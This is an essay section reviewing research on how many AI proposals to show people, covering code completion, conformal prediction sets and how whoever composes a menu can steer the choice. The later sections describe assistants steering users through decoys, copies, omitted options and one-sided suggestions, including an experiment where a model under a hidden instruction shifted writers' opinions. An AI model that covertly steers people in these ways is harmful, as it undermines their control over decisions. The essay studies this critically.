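*Understanding User Mental Models in AI-Driven Code Completion Tools* (Desolda, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 code assistants as of April 2024. Eleven showed suggestions as grey text inside the code. Only one, a prototype called TravTrans, listed possible completions in a dropdown menu.

They then held eight workshops in which 56 people discussed and sketched the assistant they would like. Three groups asked for different alternatives, mainly for problems a developer has never faced. One participant wanted "many suggestions for new things" but a single suggestion for more precise things. Four groups preferred a minimal suggestion first, with more on request. The participants were all computer science students, and 29 of them had never used such a tool, so professionals may want something else. The researchers asked what the tool should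 suggest, not how many suggestions it should show, so the other five groups may not have thought of alternatives.

Earlier research that Desolda and colleagues cite helps explain the split. Programmers in "acceleration" mode know what they are about to write and use the tool to write it faster. In "exploration" mode they are unsure how to proceed and use it to look at their options. A second suggestion mostly interrupts programmers who are accelerating, but it may be the main thing that programmers who are exploring want from the tool.

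Copilot seems to serve both modes, since it shows one suggestion and keeps any others behind a click or a shortcut. But people tend to miss suggestions they have to look for. Vaithilingam, Glassman and colleagues tested ways of presenting suggested code changes with 61 programmers in *Towards More Effective AI-Assisted Programming*. In one round, nine of 12 people used suggestions that appeared in the code, while one opened the lightbulb menu that offered the same changes. In another, two of 16 knew that the menu contained such suggestions, and neither remembered to use it. These menus held edits to existing code rather than alternative completions, but a hidden panel of alternatives probably has the same problem, which would make *k* 1 in practice for many programmers.

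Sometimes even one suggestion is too many. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, compare the time a programmer needs with and without a suggestion. Showing it can save time only if the chance that the programmer accepts it is above

(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after a rejection − time to edit the suggestion after accepting it).

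Suppose checking takes five seconds, waiting one, writing 40 and editing ten. The chance of acceptance then has to exceed 6/30, or 20 percent.

Mozannar and colleagues had two weeks of records from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions and accepted roughly a fifth of them. They couldn't predict checking time well, so they trained models to predict acceptance alone. The first model uses the code and the programmer's recent actions, before Copilot generates anything. If its prediction isn't enough to decide whether to show a suggestion, Copilot generates one and a second model uses that as well.

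On records the models had not seen, this method could have withheld 25 percent of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95 percent of those. A more aggressive setting could have withheld 53 percent, of which programmers had rejected 91 percent. Mozannar and colleagues estimate that the more aggressive setting would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5 to 45.6 percent, but they expect this to be an overestimate.

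The paper's own figures give a lower acceptance rate. Programmers accepted 225 of 1,000 suggestions. The system would hide 529, including 46 that they had accepted, which leaves 179 accepted out of 471, or 38 percent. (The published formula deducts 4.6 percent of the accepted suggestions, when it should deduct 4.6 percent of all suggestions.) The system would therefore hide about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers accepted. The cautious setting would hide about 6 percent of them, but would raise the acceptance rate only to 28 percent.

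Hiding a suggestion that the programmer would have rejected saves her time without reducing her control. But if the assistant hides one she would have accepted, she loses some control and has no way of noticing. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a shortcut that shows hidden suggestions, although few people would probably use it, judging by the lightbulb menu.

A better prediction would need information the editor doesn't have. In a smaller data set, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each moment, such as checking a suggestion or thinking about their code. A model predicted acceptance correctly 84 percent of the time with those labels and 62 percent without them.

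Acceptance is also a poor guide to which suggestion to show. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems with known solutions and used a model to predict how likely people were to accept each solution when cut off at various points. Once the first line or more was in place, the version with the highest predicted acceptance stopped within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, which is a word or part of one. People rarely reject a fragment that is obviously right, so a generator optimised for acceptance may end up offering fragments.

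### Five translations of the same program

Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) directly compared one proposal with five in *Better Together?*. They asked 32 software engineers at IBM to translate two programs from Java into Python, with 30 minutes for each. The engineers translated one program without AI help. For the other, half received one AI translation and half received five. Every AI translation contained mistakes.

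AI help halved the errors per line of code, from 0.63 to 0.31. Showing engineers five translations instead of one made no detectable difference to the errors, but they found the work more demanding and frustrating. On 20-point scales, engineers with five translations rated mental demand at 14.1, compared with 10.4 for those with one, and frustration at 9.1, compared with 4.9. Nine of the 16 people with five translations said five was too many, and only three of the 16 with one wanted more. These results support the part of premise 3 about attention, but not the part about worse choices.

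In some cases, the five translations differed little in quality. In one set, all five got the same share of the program's methods (its separate functions) right, and in another, their error rates ranged only from 0.29 to 0.34. The single translation had as few errors as the best of the five in the "better" sets but as many as the worst of the five in the "worse" sets, so the four extra translations could help much more in the worse sets. With so few people, an average over both kinds of set could easily miss that benefit.

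The engineers could also use more than one translation. Some copied the best-looking version of each method from across the set, while others repaired one translation and consulted the rest when they got stuck. A translation that is worse overall can therefore still be useful, because it may contain the only working version of a method.

The engineers had no easy way to find out which parts worked. They had no ready-made tests, and many never ran their code, although running it would have exposed many of the errors. The experiment therefore shows how useful five untested proposals are. Five proposals that a machine had already checked would probably be more useful.

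### Testing first, then grouping by behaviour

AlphaCode, which DeepMind built for programming contests, did this checking on a huge scale. Current models are much better programmers, but its method of composing a shortlist still makes sense. A contest problem comes with a few example inputs and their correct outputs, and a judge then runs each submission on hidden tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how the system reduced up to a million programs to ten submissions:

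1. It wrote half of the programs in Python and half in C++, and put random topic labels and difficulty ratings in the prompt to make them more varied.
2. It ran every program on the examples and discarded those that failed, about 99 percent of them.
3. A second model invented new inputs. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on these and grouped the ones that produced the same outputs.
4. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

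The third step works even though nobody knows the correct outputs for the invented inputs, because it only checks whether two programs produce the same outputs.

Suppose 100 programs pass the examples, of which 60 behave in one way, 30 in another and 10 in a third. Three programs picked at random would cover all three behaviours only 11 percent of the time, and would all come from the largest group 21 percent of the time. If the system instead groups the programs by behaviour and picks one from each group, it always covers all three. It shows the program from the largest group first because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can go wrong in many ways.

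With 100,000 programs per problem, grouping raised the share of problems solved from 27.7 to 29.6 percent on the test set, and from 28.2 to 31.8 percent on the problems used during development. The gains were modest, and the chooser was an automatic judge that could try ten programs without the fatigue a person might feel.

Grouping may be more useful to a person because it also shows where the programs behave differently. An assistant could tell the programmer that on an empty list, one version returns zero and the other stops with an error. She can decide which she wants in a few seconds without reading either program, which removes most of the work of examining them.

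### Several agents on one task

Newer tools let users choose between whole pieces of work. Version 2.0 of the AI code editor Cursor can run up to eight agents at once on a single prompt, according to its release notes, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*. Each agent works in its own copy of the code, so they don't overwrite each other's files. Thurrott's *Cursor 2.0 Arrives with Multi-Agent Interface* reports the company's claim that running agents in parallel significantly improves the final output.

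In the forum thread *Cursor 2.0.x*, a user asked why anyone would run the same prompt several times with the same model, since the results would presumably be very similar. Another user replied that models can take very different approaches to challenging or visual tasks, and said they use the feature to see two approaches to a hard task. Both could be right, depending on the task. Repeated requests for a metaphor mostly produced rivers, and a routine code change may have an equally obvious answer, but a hard task leaves more room for the results to differ.

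The number of agents doesn't always equal the number of proposals the developer sees. Cursor's *Multitask, Worktrees, and Multi-root Workspaces* describes a command that splits a large task into pieces and gives each piece to a different agent. Ten agents may then produce a single proposal, which the developer can only accept or reject.

Whole code changes take far longer to review than a single suggested line. The best evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed. Compared with early 2025, the number of proposed changes eventually grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

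| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People approved about half of all changes without comment, both before and after. They may have read some of these changes carefully, so we can't tell how many changes nobody read properly. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though they note that their measures miss many kinds of defect.

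These reviewers judged only one version of each change, but the typical AI-written change was 66 lines long. Eight versions of that length would total 528 lines, and a developer would have to compare them as well as check them. A developer who is short of time will probably read eight summaries instead, and will then depend on how well the agents describe their own work. Running the tests first and showing her only two or three versions that pass and behave differently would leave her with an amount of code she can read.

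An agent can also ask the developer to choose among a few prepared answers before it writes any code, such as whether to store customer records in the existing database or in a separate file. She can read the answers in seconds, but she has to predict what each one will lead to, whereas with finished versions she can run the code and see.

### Whether a better model needs only one proposal

In the forum thread *How to display multiple code completion suggestions*, a user asked whether Cursor could offer several completions, as Copilot does. danperks, who refers to Cursor as "we", replied that several suggestions are necessary only when the AI can't be trusted to give the right answer the first time, and that Cursor would rather improve the first answer than let the AI "have another go". The user answered that seeing solutions side by side also helps people spot mistakes, get fresh ideas and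 choose the best fit.

Cursor's argument is sound when only one answer is correct. If the first suggestion is right 60 percent of the time, a second can help in at most 40 percent of cases. If the first is right 98 percent of the time, a second can help in at most 2 percent and is hardly worth reading. Most mid-line completions are like this. Running eight agents on one prompt is consistent with the argument if the aim is to get a hard task right at least once.

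But somebody has to establish that the first answer is reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule for checking AI drafts in general. To justify skipping review when an error rate below *q* is acceptable, you need about 3/*q* checks in a row without an error. For an error rate of 1 percent that means 300 checks, because a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 only about 5 percent of the time. Trusting a model without such a record can let errors through. When reviewers in the paper's experiment were told that 3 percent of drafts contained an error and the true rate was 30 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, compared with none when they knew the true rate. The reviewers appear to have been simulated, so the numbers may not carry over to people.

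The argument fails when several answers are correct and developers value them differently. Suppose a program has to look up customer records. One version runs in 5 milliseconds but needs 200 lines of code, because it stores earlier results. Another runs in 50 milliseconds and needs 20 lines. Both pass every test. If 60 percent of the developers who make this request would prefer the short version, a model that knows nothing else about them can satisfy at most 60 percent with one proposal, however well it programs. Showing both versions could satisfy them all. Developers will still have different preferences as models improve, and as fewer proposals contain mistakes, more of the choices left to developers will be between correct programs.

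A better model will often work out what the developer wants from her project, and Cursor could argue that this is part of finding the right answer. One proposal may be enough if the rest of her code is short and plain, or if her instructions mention a speed requirement. Four of the eight workshop groups wanted an assistant that follows their own or their company's coding style. But the choice between the two versions may depend on how many customers the company expects next year, or on who will maintain the program after she leaves, and the code is unlikely to include either. She may not think about these things until she sees that the faster version is ten times as long.

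AlphaCode would group the two versions together because they give the same outputs, so she wouldn't see this choice. They are near-duplicates to a contest judge who checks only outputs, but not to her. A code assistant could first use outputs to remove the programs that don't work, then show her the fastest and the shortest of the rest.

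## Decisions with a right answer: letting the menu grow with uncertainty

A designer can use the record of how a system's past diagnoses turned out to decide how many answers to show, although a new diagnosis can't be tried out before anyone reads it, the way a code assistant can run a program. Tasks like diagnosis have a right answer, so an experimenter can mark each choice. They therefore test premise 5 more strictly than emails or posters do. The premise is that people choose at least as well from a few different proposals as from a longer list of similar ones.

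### How past cases set the length of the menu

A *prediction set* is a menu of possible answers whose size grows with the system's uncertainty. *Conformal prediction* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005) builds prediction sets that contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90 percent.

Suppose a model reads each referral letter that arrives at the clinic and gives each of four departments a probability of being the right one for the patient. The clinic takes nine past patients whose right department it now knows, and finds that the model gave the right department probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The lowest is 0.20, so each new patient's menu will contain every department with a probability of at least 0.20.

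If the model gives skin a probability of 0.90 for the next letter, the menu lists only the skin department. If it gives heart 0.40, lungs 0.30, stomach 0.22 and skin 0.08, the menu lists heart, lungs and stomach.

This works 90 percent of the time if the new patient is the same kind of patient as the nine old ones. Each of the ten is then equally likely to be the one whose right department got the lowest probability, so the new patient is that one only one time in ten. The other nine times, the right department has a probability of at least 0.20 and is on the menu. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, although with a poor model the menus must be longer to reach 90 percent.

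With *n* past cases and an allowed error rate α, the designer ranks the cases from highest probability to lowest and sets the cut-off at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 cases and an error rate of 10 percent, the cut-off is the 90th case.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that people sometimes think this guarantee applies to the case in front of them, when it is only an average across cases. If two thirds of patients need the skin department, the menu could include the right department for 98 percent of them but only 74 percent of everyone else, and still include it 90 percent of the time overall. The guarantee also fails if the clinic starts to see a different kind of patient. Nine past cases are too few in practice, because by chance they could easily produce menus that include the right department less than 80 percent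 of the time. With a thousand cases, the figure would usually be within two percentage points of 90.

### Flexible menus against fixed ones

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave each of 450 people one of three tasks. The tasks were to name an everyday object in a photo that appeared for 0.22 seconds, pick the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decide what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a company or a body of water. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three likeliest answers and 50 saw a conformal set. Everyone could choose any answer, including one not shown. The researchers set the cut-off so that the conformal sets contained the right answer about as often as the lists of three did.

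| | Photos | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Model's first answer is right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| List of three contains the right answer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Conformal set contains the right answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Gain in accuracy, list of three over no help | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
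| Gain in accuracy, conformal set over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gain in accuracy, conformal set over list of three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The gains are in standard deviations of people's scores. On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three. On the emotion task, they got 59.1 percent right instead of 55.4 percent.

The effect on speed was less consistent. People classified names faster with conformal sets than with either alternative (by 0.9 standard deviations), but no other difference in time was significant, and people judging emotions were fastest with no help. The time it takes to read suggestions can cancel out the time saved by having fewer answers to consider.

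The conformal sets were shorter on average than the lists of three, so the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of varying the menu's length from that of shortening it. In a follow-up on emotions, Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient method that produced sets averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell to 56.9 percent. For sets of any given size, people did about equally well with both methods, but the less efficient one produced fewer sets with only one answer.

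Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from menus of one, which work as plain advice. Neither the lists nor the sets showed how the model ranked its answers, so people could tell which answer it ranked first only when they saw a single suggestion. On emotions, the model's top answer was right 67.2 percent of the time, so anyone who copied it every time would have beaten the average person in all three groups. The model alone also did better than people on names. On photos, people did better than the model even without help, and its suggestions tended to make them less accurate for objects it recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets.

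This supports showing only a few proposals, but it is hardly evidence about whether they should differ from each other. The answers were distinct emotions, so no list contained near-duplicates, and neither method selected answers for variety.

### A limit the person has to accept

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed a system in which the person has to pick from the set. People then don't need to learn when to trust the system. But the designer faces a trade-off, because a shorter set is easier to choose from but more often leaves out the right answer, which makes it impossible for the person to choose correctly. The paper tested the system only in simulations.

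In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) then tested it on 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 distorted photos into 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck. Under the strict limit, they could choose only from the set. Under the optional one, they could also click "Other" and pick any category. People working alone were right 76.0 percent of the time, and the model behind the sets 84.8 percent. At every cut-off that gave competitive results, people were more accurate under the strict limit than under the optional one.

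A strict limit can lead to more right answers than an optional one because people have many more chances to leave a good set than a bad one. Suppose the set contains the right answer in 950 of 1,000 cases. In the other 50, people can be right only by choosing outside the set, and they might manage that in, say, 20. But if they also leave the set in 4 percent of the 950 cases where it contains the right answer, they make 38 mistakes. Unless they would have got about half of those 38 wrong anyway, they would do better under the strict limit. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) also favors a strict limit because an optional one works well only if people know when to leave the set.

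To explain their result, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared cases under the optional limit. Consistently more people failed when the set contained the right answer than succeeded when it didn't. This is only a partial explanation, because some of the people who failed picked a wrong answer from inside the set, which a strict limit wouldn't have prevented. The measured difference in accuracy doesn't depend on the explanation, however.

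The experiment also bears on premise 3, that extra proposals make the chooser less likely to pick the right one. When the set contained the right answer, people were more likely to pick it from a shorter set, except when the photo was easy. But every extra answer in these sets was wrong, so it could only mislead, whereas a fourth plan for the head of the clinic might be better than the other three.

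Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez use this pattern to find the best cut-off quickly. They assume that someone who picks the right answer from a long set would also pick it from any shorter set that contains it, and that someone who misses it in a short set would also miss it in a longer one. The designer can then infer from each choice what would have happened under many cut-offs, and so needs fewer trials. Nobody can check this assumption for a single choice, because a person can see a photo for the first time only once, but the averages are consistent with it.

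The participants were members of the public sorting photos, and the best cut-off could be quite different for doctors. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with experts but note that these would be expensive, since even their own study cost £7,150.

### The wildfire game

Many decisions come in a series, and each one affects the next. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) strictly limited people's choices in one such series, a game about a forest fire.

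The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, every burning tile may set fire to its healthy neighbours. Tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. The player puts out one burning tile per step, and the others burn out after three steps. When the fire is over, the player scores a point for each healthy tile left. The researchers recruited 1,600 people, who each played ten games.

An AI system that had trained on 150,000 simulated games estimated how well the rest of the game would go if the player put out each burning tile. The researchers rescaled these estimates to run from 0 to 1. The player could then choose any tile that met the condition

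score of the tile ≥ score of the best tile − ε,

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. The game showed all other burning tiles in faded colours and did not let the player select them.

Suppose five tiles are burning, with scores of 1, 0.95, 0.91, 0.60 and 0. At ε = 0.1, the player can choose among the first three. At ε = 0.5, the fourth joins them. At ε = 1, all five are available, and at ε = 0 only the best one is, so the AI system in effect plays alone. (The actual rule also adds a small random bonus to every score except the best. Without it, a tiny change in ε could suddenly add or remove a tile, and the search for the best ε relies on results changing smoothly.)

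A single value of ε produces menus of different lengths. The player can choose among several tiles when they are about equally urgent, but may have no choice when one is clearly the most urgent. The planning method Hop, Skip and Jump also starts by setting a limit on how much worse than the best a plan may be, but it then searches for plans that differ from each other. The wildfire rule instead includes every tile that is nearly as urgent as the top one, so the menu may consist of three neighbouring tiles.

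The search for the best ε works as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves.
2. Have people play a number of games with ε at the midpoint of each interval, and average the results.
3. Discard any interval whose midpoint did much worse than the best midpoint.
4. Cut the remaining intervals in half and repeat, with more games per midpoint and a smaller margin for discarding.

A small change in ε can change the average result only by a limited amount, so the midpoint is a reasonable guide to the values around it. The researchers first collected 400 games at each of about 40 values of ε, then tested the search on that data. In the run they illustrate, the search was allowed 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people actually played, so tuning a real system this way would still take a lot of games.

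At ε = 1, players were on their own and did far worse than the AI system. They beat the AI system at several other values of ε. The best setting was around 0.1, which gave players a little freedom. Their average reward there was 29.65 percent higher than that of unaided players and 2.31 percent higher than that of the AI system alone.

The AI system playing alone achieved roughly 94 percent of the improvement. The reward is a negative number that counts the tiles that catch fire, with slightly less weight on later ones. For every 100 tiles that unaided players lost, the AI system lost about 72 and the players it supported lost about 70. The players' contribution may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best ε using the same games in which they measured its benefit. But the difference between supported players and the AI system was still significant when the researchers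 combined all games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12.

Players still added something, even though the AI system was much better at the game and had access to the same map. This may be because its estimates were least reliable for tiles with nearly equal scores, which were the tiles the rule let players choose among. The theorem about passing two items to a person relies on a similar benefit from independent judgment. In a real fire, the person might also know things that aren't on the map, such as which road is blocked, and a larger ε might then be best.

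### Choosing within the set

A prediction set lists answers for an expert to consider but doesn't show how to choose among them. Hullman and colleagues argue that this leaves no definition of what it means to use a set well. With accurate probabilities, a doctor can weigh each diagnosis by its likelihood and by the harm of getting it wrong. If she sees only the set {melanoma, psoriasis}, she can't tell whether the probability of melanoma is 60 percent or 6 percent.

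Hullman and colleagues describe several ways she could use the set. She could make her own diagnosis first and then check it against the set. She could consider only the two diagnoses in the set, either treating them as equally likely or relying on how common each is among her patients. Or she could prepare for the worst and refer the patient for melanoma, since missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary appointment. Hullman and colleagues report that Kiyani and others proved this last strategy is best for a very cautious person who knows only the set and its guarantee. For anyone less cautious, there is no single best strategy.

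So two doctors with the same patient and the same set could reasonably act differently. Designers could reduce this problem by showing probabilities with the set, but doctors might then just take the top answer.

Hullman and colleagues also object that most of these experiments measure decision quality by accuracy. By that measure, a missed melanoma is as bad as a needless referral, and a sensible decision counts as wrong if the patient happens to have the less likely condition. Both problems arise in medicine but not in sorting photos of bears and clocks.

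Another difficulty is that the expert often has information the model lacks. A patient may have told the doctor that the mark on her arm appeared after a burn. The model's set doesn't reflect this, so it may leave out the diagnosis that the doctor now has good reason to favour. If the doctor had no information beyond the model's, Hullman and colleagues would expect automation to produce the best decisions, though an organisation might still want a doctor involved for liability reasons. The case for asking the doctor is strongest when she has more information, which is also when strictly limiting her to the model's set is most likely to hinder her.

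### Better results with less say

These experiments show that a narrower menu can improve results while giving the person less say in the decision. In the photo experiment, letting the model decide alone would have raised accuracy from 76.0 to 84.8 percent but left people no say. The strict systems leave people some choice only because doing so produces better results. If the best ε had been 0, the search would have selected it, and the players would have had no choice to make.

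The photo experiment couldn't measure real control, because everyone had the same goal, to name the object correctly. Everyone in the wildfire game also had the same goal, to save as many tiles as possible. Suppose one player cares most about a cabin in the corner of the forest. The burning tile next to it scores only 0.6, because putting it out saves few trees. With ε at 0.1 and a best score of 1, she can't select that tile. Even if her score is excellent, she has no control over the cabin, which is just as likely to burn as if she didn't care about it.

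The trade is easiest to accept when everyone agrees on what a good result is and the system's score measures it. A patient with a mark on her arm wants the right diagnosis and cares little how much say the doctor had in it. If a strict limit makes doctors more accurate, she has good reason to want one. But patients may want different treatments. One may accept a large scar to be as safe as possible, while another would rather wait and have regular checks. A system that showed only the treatments with nearly the highest average survival could leave out the option the second patient would choose after careful thought.

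The same applies to the clinic's waiting times. The head of the clinic could reasonably let the assistant rule out reminder systems that have failed in similar clinics, because whether they work is a question of fact. But she and her staff should decide whether shorter waits are worth working evenings. If the assistant showed only plans within 10 percent of the shortest expected wait, it would make part of that decision for her, because she would never see a plan that spares the staff evening work but cuts waits slightly less.

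It also matters who sets the tolerance. If the head of the clinic sets it herself and can change it later, she gives up some control over individual decisions but keeps control over the policy, as people do when they set a spending limit on their own bank card. If the supplier sets it to maximise an average across all clinics, she loses control over the policy as well.

### What an override changes

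An override lets people choose an answer outside a short menu, but it can also make them less accurate. In the photo experiment, people who could click "Other" were less accurate than people who couldn't. However, they knew nothing about the photos that the model didn't. An expert who has talked to the patient may be much better at judging when to choose an answer outside the menu, but none of these experiments tested that.

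An override can protect a person's control even if she never uses it, because control depends on whether the outcome would have been different if she had wanted something else. If the player who cares about the cabin could unlock the faded tile, she would control what happens to the cabin, and a player who doesn't care about it would lose nothing by leaving the tile locked. But this holds only if people know about the override and can use it in time. An override hidden in a menu would probably help them as little as the lightbulb helped programmers.

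"Other" was also a very easy override. A designer could first ask for a short reason or a second opinion. That might discourage careless overrides more than well-founded ones, since a doctor who knows about the burn can explain in one line why she disagrees. It could also discourage a doctor who is right but busy, so this would need testing.

Without an override, some people will have to give an answer they believe is wrong. If the menu contains the right diagnosis 95 percent of the time, 50 patients in every 1,000 have a condition that isn't on it, and a doctor who recognises the condition has to sign a false diagnosis. Higher average accuracy doesn't make that acceptable, particularly if she is held responsible for the diagnosis. She should at least be able to refuse to choose and pass the case to a colleague. The clinic can then check how those cases turn out, and if she was usually right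 to refuse, the menu is too narrow.

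## When whoever composes the menu steers the choice

A doctor who can refuse every diagnosis on a menu still has no say in what the menu contains. Premise 6 is that whoever composes the menu does not steer the chooser through it. Steering can be deliberate, as when a supplier favours plans that need its own software, or it can be an unintended result of a model's training.

An assistant that composes the menu has plenty of room to steer the choice. Picking three proposals from 100 candidates means choosing one of 161,700 possible menus, which takes about 17.3 bits of information. The head of the clinic then picks one of the three, which takes about 1.6 bits. By this count, the assistant does 92 percent of the selecting.

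The count is a little unfair to her, because most of the 17.3 bits go into settling which two losing proposals appear next to the winner. If we ask only which of the 100 candidates becomes the outcome, narrowing them to three takes 5.1 bits and picking one takes 1.6, which raises her share to 24 percent. (The losers can still matter, since they may affect which proposal she picks.)

The assistant's share can also work in her favour. Suppose it knows she has no money for evening staff and removes every plan that needs them. With a different budget she would have seen a different menu, so this part of the selection depends on what she wants and adds to her control. But a supplier that removes every plan that doesn't use its booking software would do so whatever she wanted. She can't tell which happened by looking at the three plans that remain.

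### Straw options and decoys

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, complained in his memoir *White House Years* (1979) that government departments would offer the president several options of which only one was serious, and put that one in the middle. He was competing with those departments for influence, so he had reasons to make them look bad. In his joke version, the options were nuclear war, present policy and surrender. These options are very different, but a president with the formal right to choose among them has no real decision to make.

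An assistant that favours telephone triage could steer the choice by listing it between opening all night and turning away every new patient. This could also happen by accident. If a designer asks for three plans that differ as much as possible and only one good plan exists, the other two will not be serious options. The designer can check for this by asking, for each plan, whether any sensible person would rank it first.

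A subtler method is to add a *decoy*, an option that is clearly worse than the one the composer favours but not clearly worse than its rival. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding a decoy can make the favoured option more popular. In an example from Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational* (2008), students chose between two subscriptions to *The Economist*: the website alone for $59, or print plus website for $125. Thirty-two percent chose print plus website. Ariely then offered other students a third option, print alone for $125. Nobody chose it, but 84 percent of these students chose print plus website.

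Later attempts to produce the effect often failed. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that it mostly appeared when numbers described the options, and seldom when people saw pictures or tried the products. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Decoys are therefore probably a minor risk when the assistant proposes drafts or images, but they may be a larger one when it sums up each plan in two numbers, such as its cost and how many days it cuts from the wait.

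The compromise effect, which may have played a part in the study of posters, can also help whoever composes the menu steer the choice. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992) asked people to choose between a camera for about $170 and one for about $240, and they split evenly. When a third camera for about $470 was added, 57 percent chose the $240 one. A buyer who knows little about cameras may reasonably take the range of prices as a hint about what most people need, but the hint can mislead if whoever chose the range wanted to steer the buyer.

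### Nine copies of a rival

A composer can also add copies. Suppose the head of the clinic values telephone triage one unit above a text-message reminder and makes mistakes according to the logistic model, with γ = 1. She then picks triage over a single reminder with probability

*e* / (*e* + 1) = 73 percent.

If the menu has nine equally good copies of the reminder, the probability falls to

*e* / (*e* + 9) = 23 percent.

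Nobody has told her anything false, and her opinion of triage hasn't changed. The model gives each copy its own random error, so she has nine chances to overrate one. A menu of ten proposals also seems to offer more choice than a menu of two.

The economist Gerard Debreu objected to this kind of rule in 1960 with an example about music recordings. In a simplified version, a person is indifferent between a piece by Debussy and a symphony by Beethoven. If the shop gets a second recording of the same symphony, the chance of picking Debussy falls from a half to a third under the rule. But someone choosing between composers should still pick Debussy about half the time. Tversky argued similarly in 1972 that people often choose a feature they want and drop every option without it, so a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. If so, the nine reminders would compete mainly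 with each other.

A common extension of the logistic model covers both possibilities by replacing the 9 in the formula with 9^λ, where λ is 1 if she treats the copies as separate options and 0 if she treats them as one. At λ = 0 the chance that she picks triage is back at 73 percent, and at λ = ½ it is 48 percent. Her λ will depend on whether she recognises the copies. She would easily see that nine text messages are alike, but she might not notice if nine long plans all rested on the same doubtful assumption. Labelled headings would also help her recognise the copies.

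### A varied menu with something missing

Even with copies and straw options removed, whoever composes the menu can still leave out a good plan. Suppose there is a fourth good plan, in which the clinic sends some of its patients to a neighbouring hospital, and any two of the four plans are 1 apart. Every menu of three plans has a diversity of 2 by Weitzman's measure. A supplier that charges the clinic per patient could therefore always omit this plan without changing the diversity score.

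An auditor who looks only at menus would therefore miss this kind of steering. She would also need to see the candidates the assistant discarded, and even those would not help if it never generated the missing plan. Measures based on expected utility of selection could reveal the omission, but only if somebody had given enough weight to people who want that plan.

### Assistants with a slant

Experiments on writing assistants show how much one-sided proposals can influence people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote without suggestions. The others saw suggested text at the cursor about a second and a half after they paused. GPT-3, an early large language model, generated the suggestions under a hidden instruction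 to argue either for or against social media. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ignore it or ask for another.

People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28 percent of their sentences and that it is bad in 38 percent. With the favourable assistant, people were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and with the critical one they were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. (These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably ratios of odds. Doubling the odds would raise 28 percent to about 44 percent.)

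Laziness explains only part of this. On average, people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. People who finished quickly moved further towards the assistant's side. But those who spent four to six minutes on their post still moved by 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 across all participants.

Their opinions moved too, though less. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. The survey came soon after the writing, so it didn't measure how long the change lasted.

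Few people noticed the slant, even though 86 percent of the complete sentences the assistants suggested supported the intended side. Among people who agreed with their assistant, 10 percent found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. Commercial assistants may be less one-sided, which could make their influence weaker but harder to notice.

A small earlier study suggests how this steering works. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) watched 14 amateur writers in India review films with suggestions from a model trained on either positive or negative reviews. Writers took parts of suggestions even when they disagreed with the whole, and some changed their plans for the review. Everyone wrote a review without suggestions first, so practice may explain some of the differences between the unaided and aided reviews.

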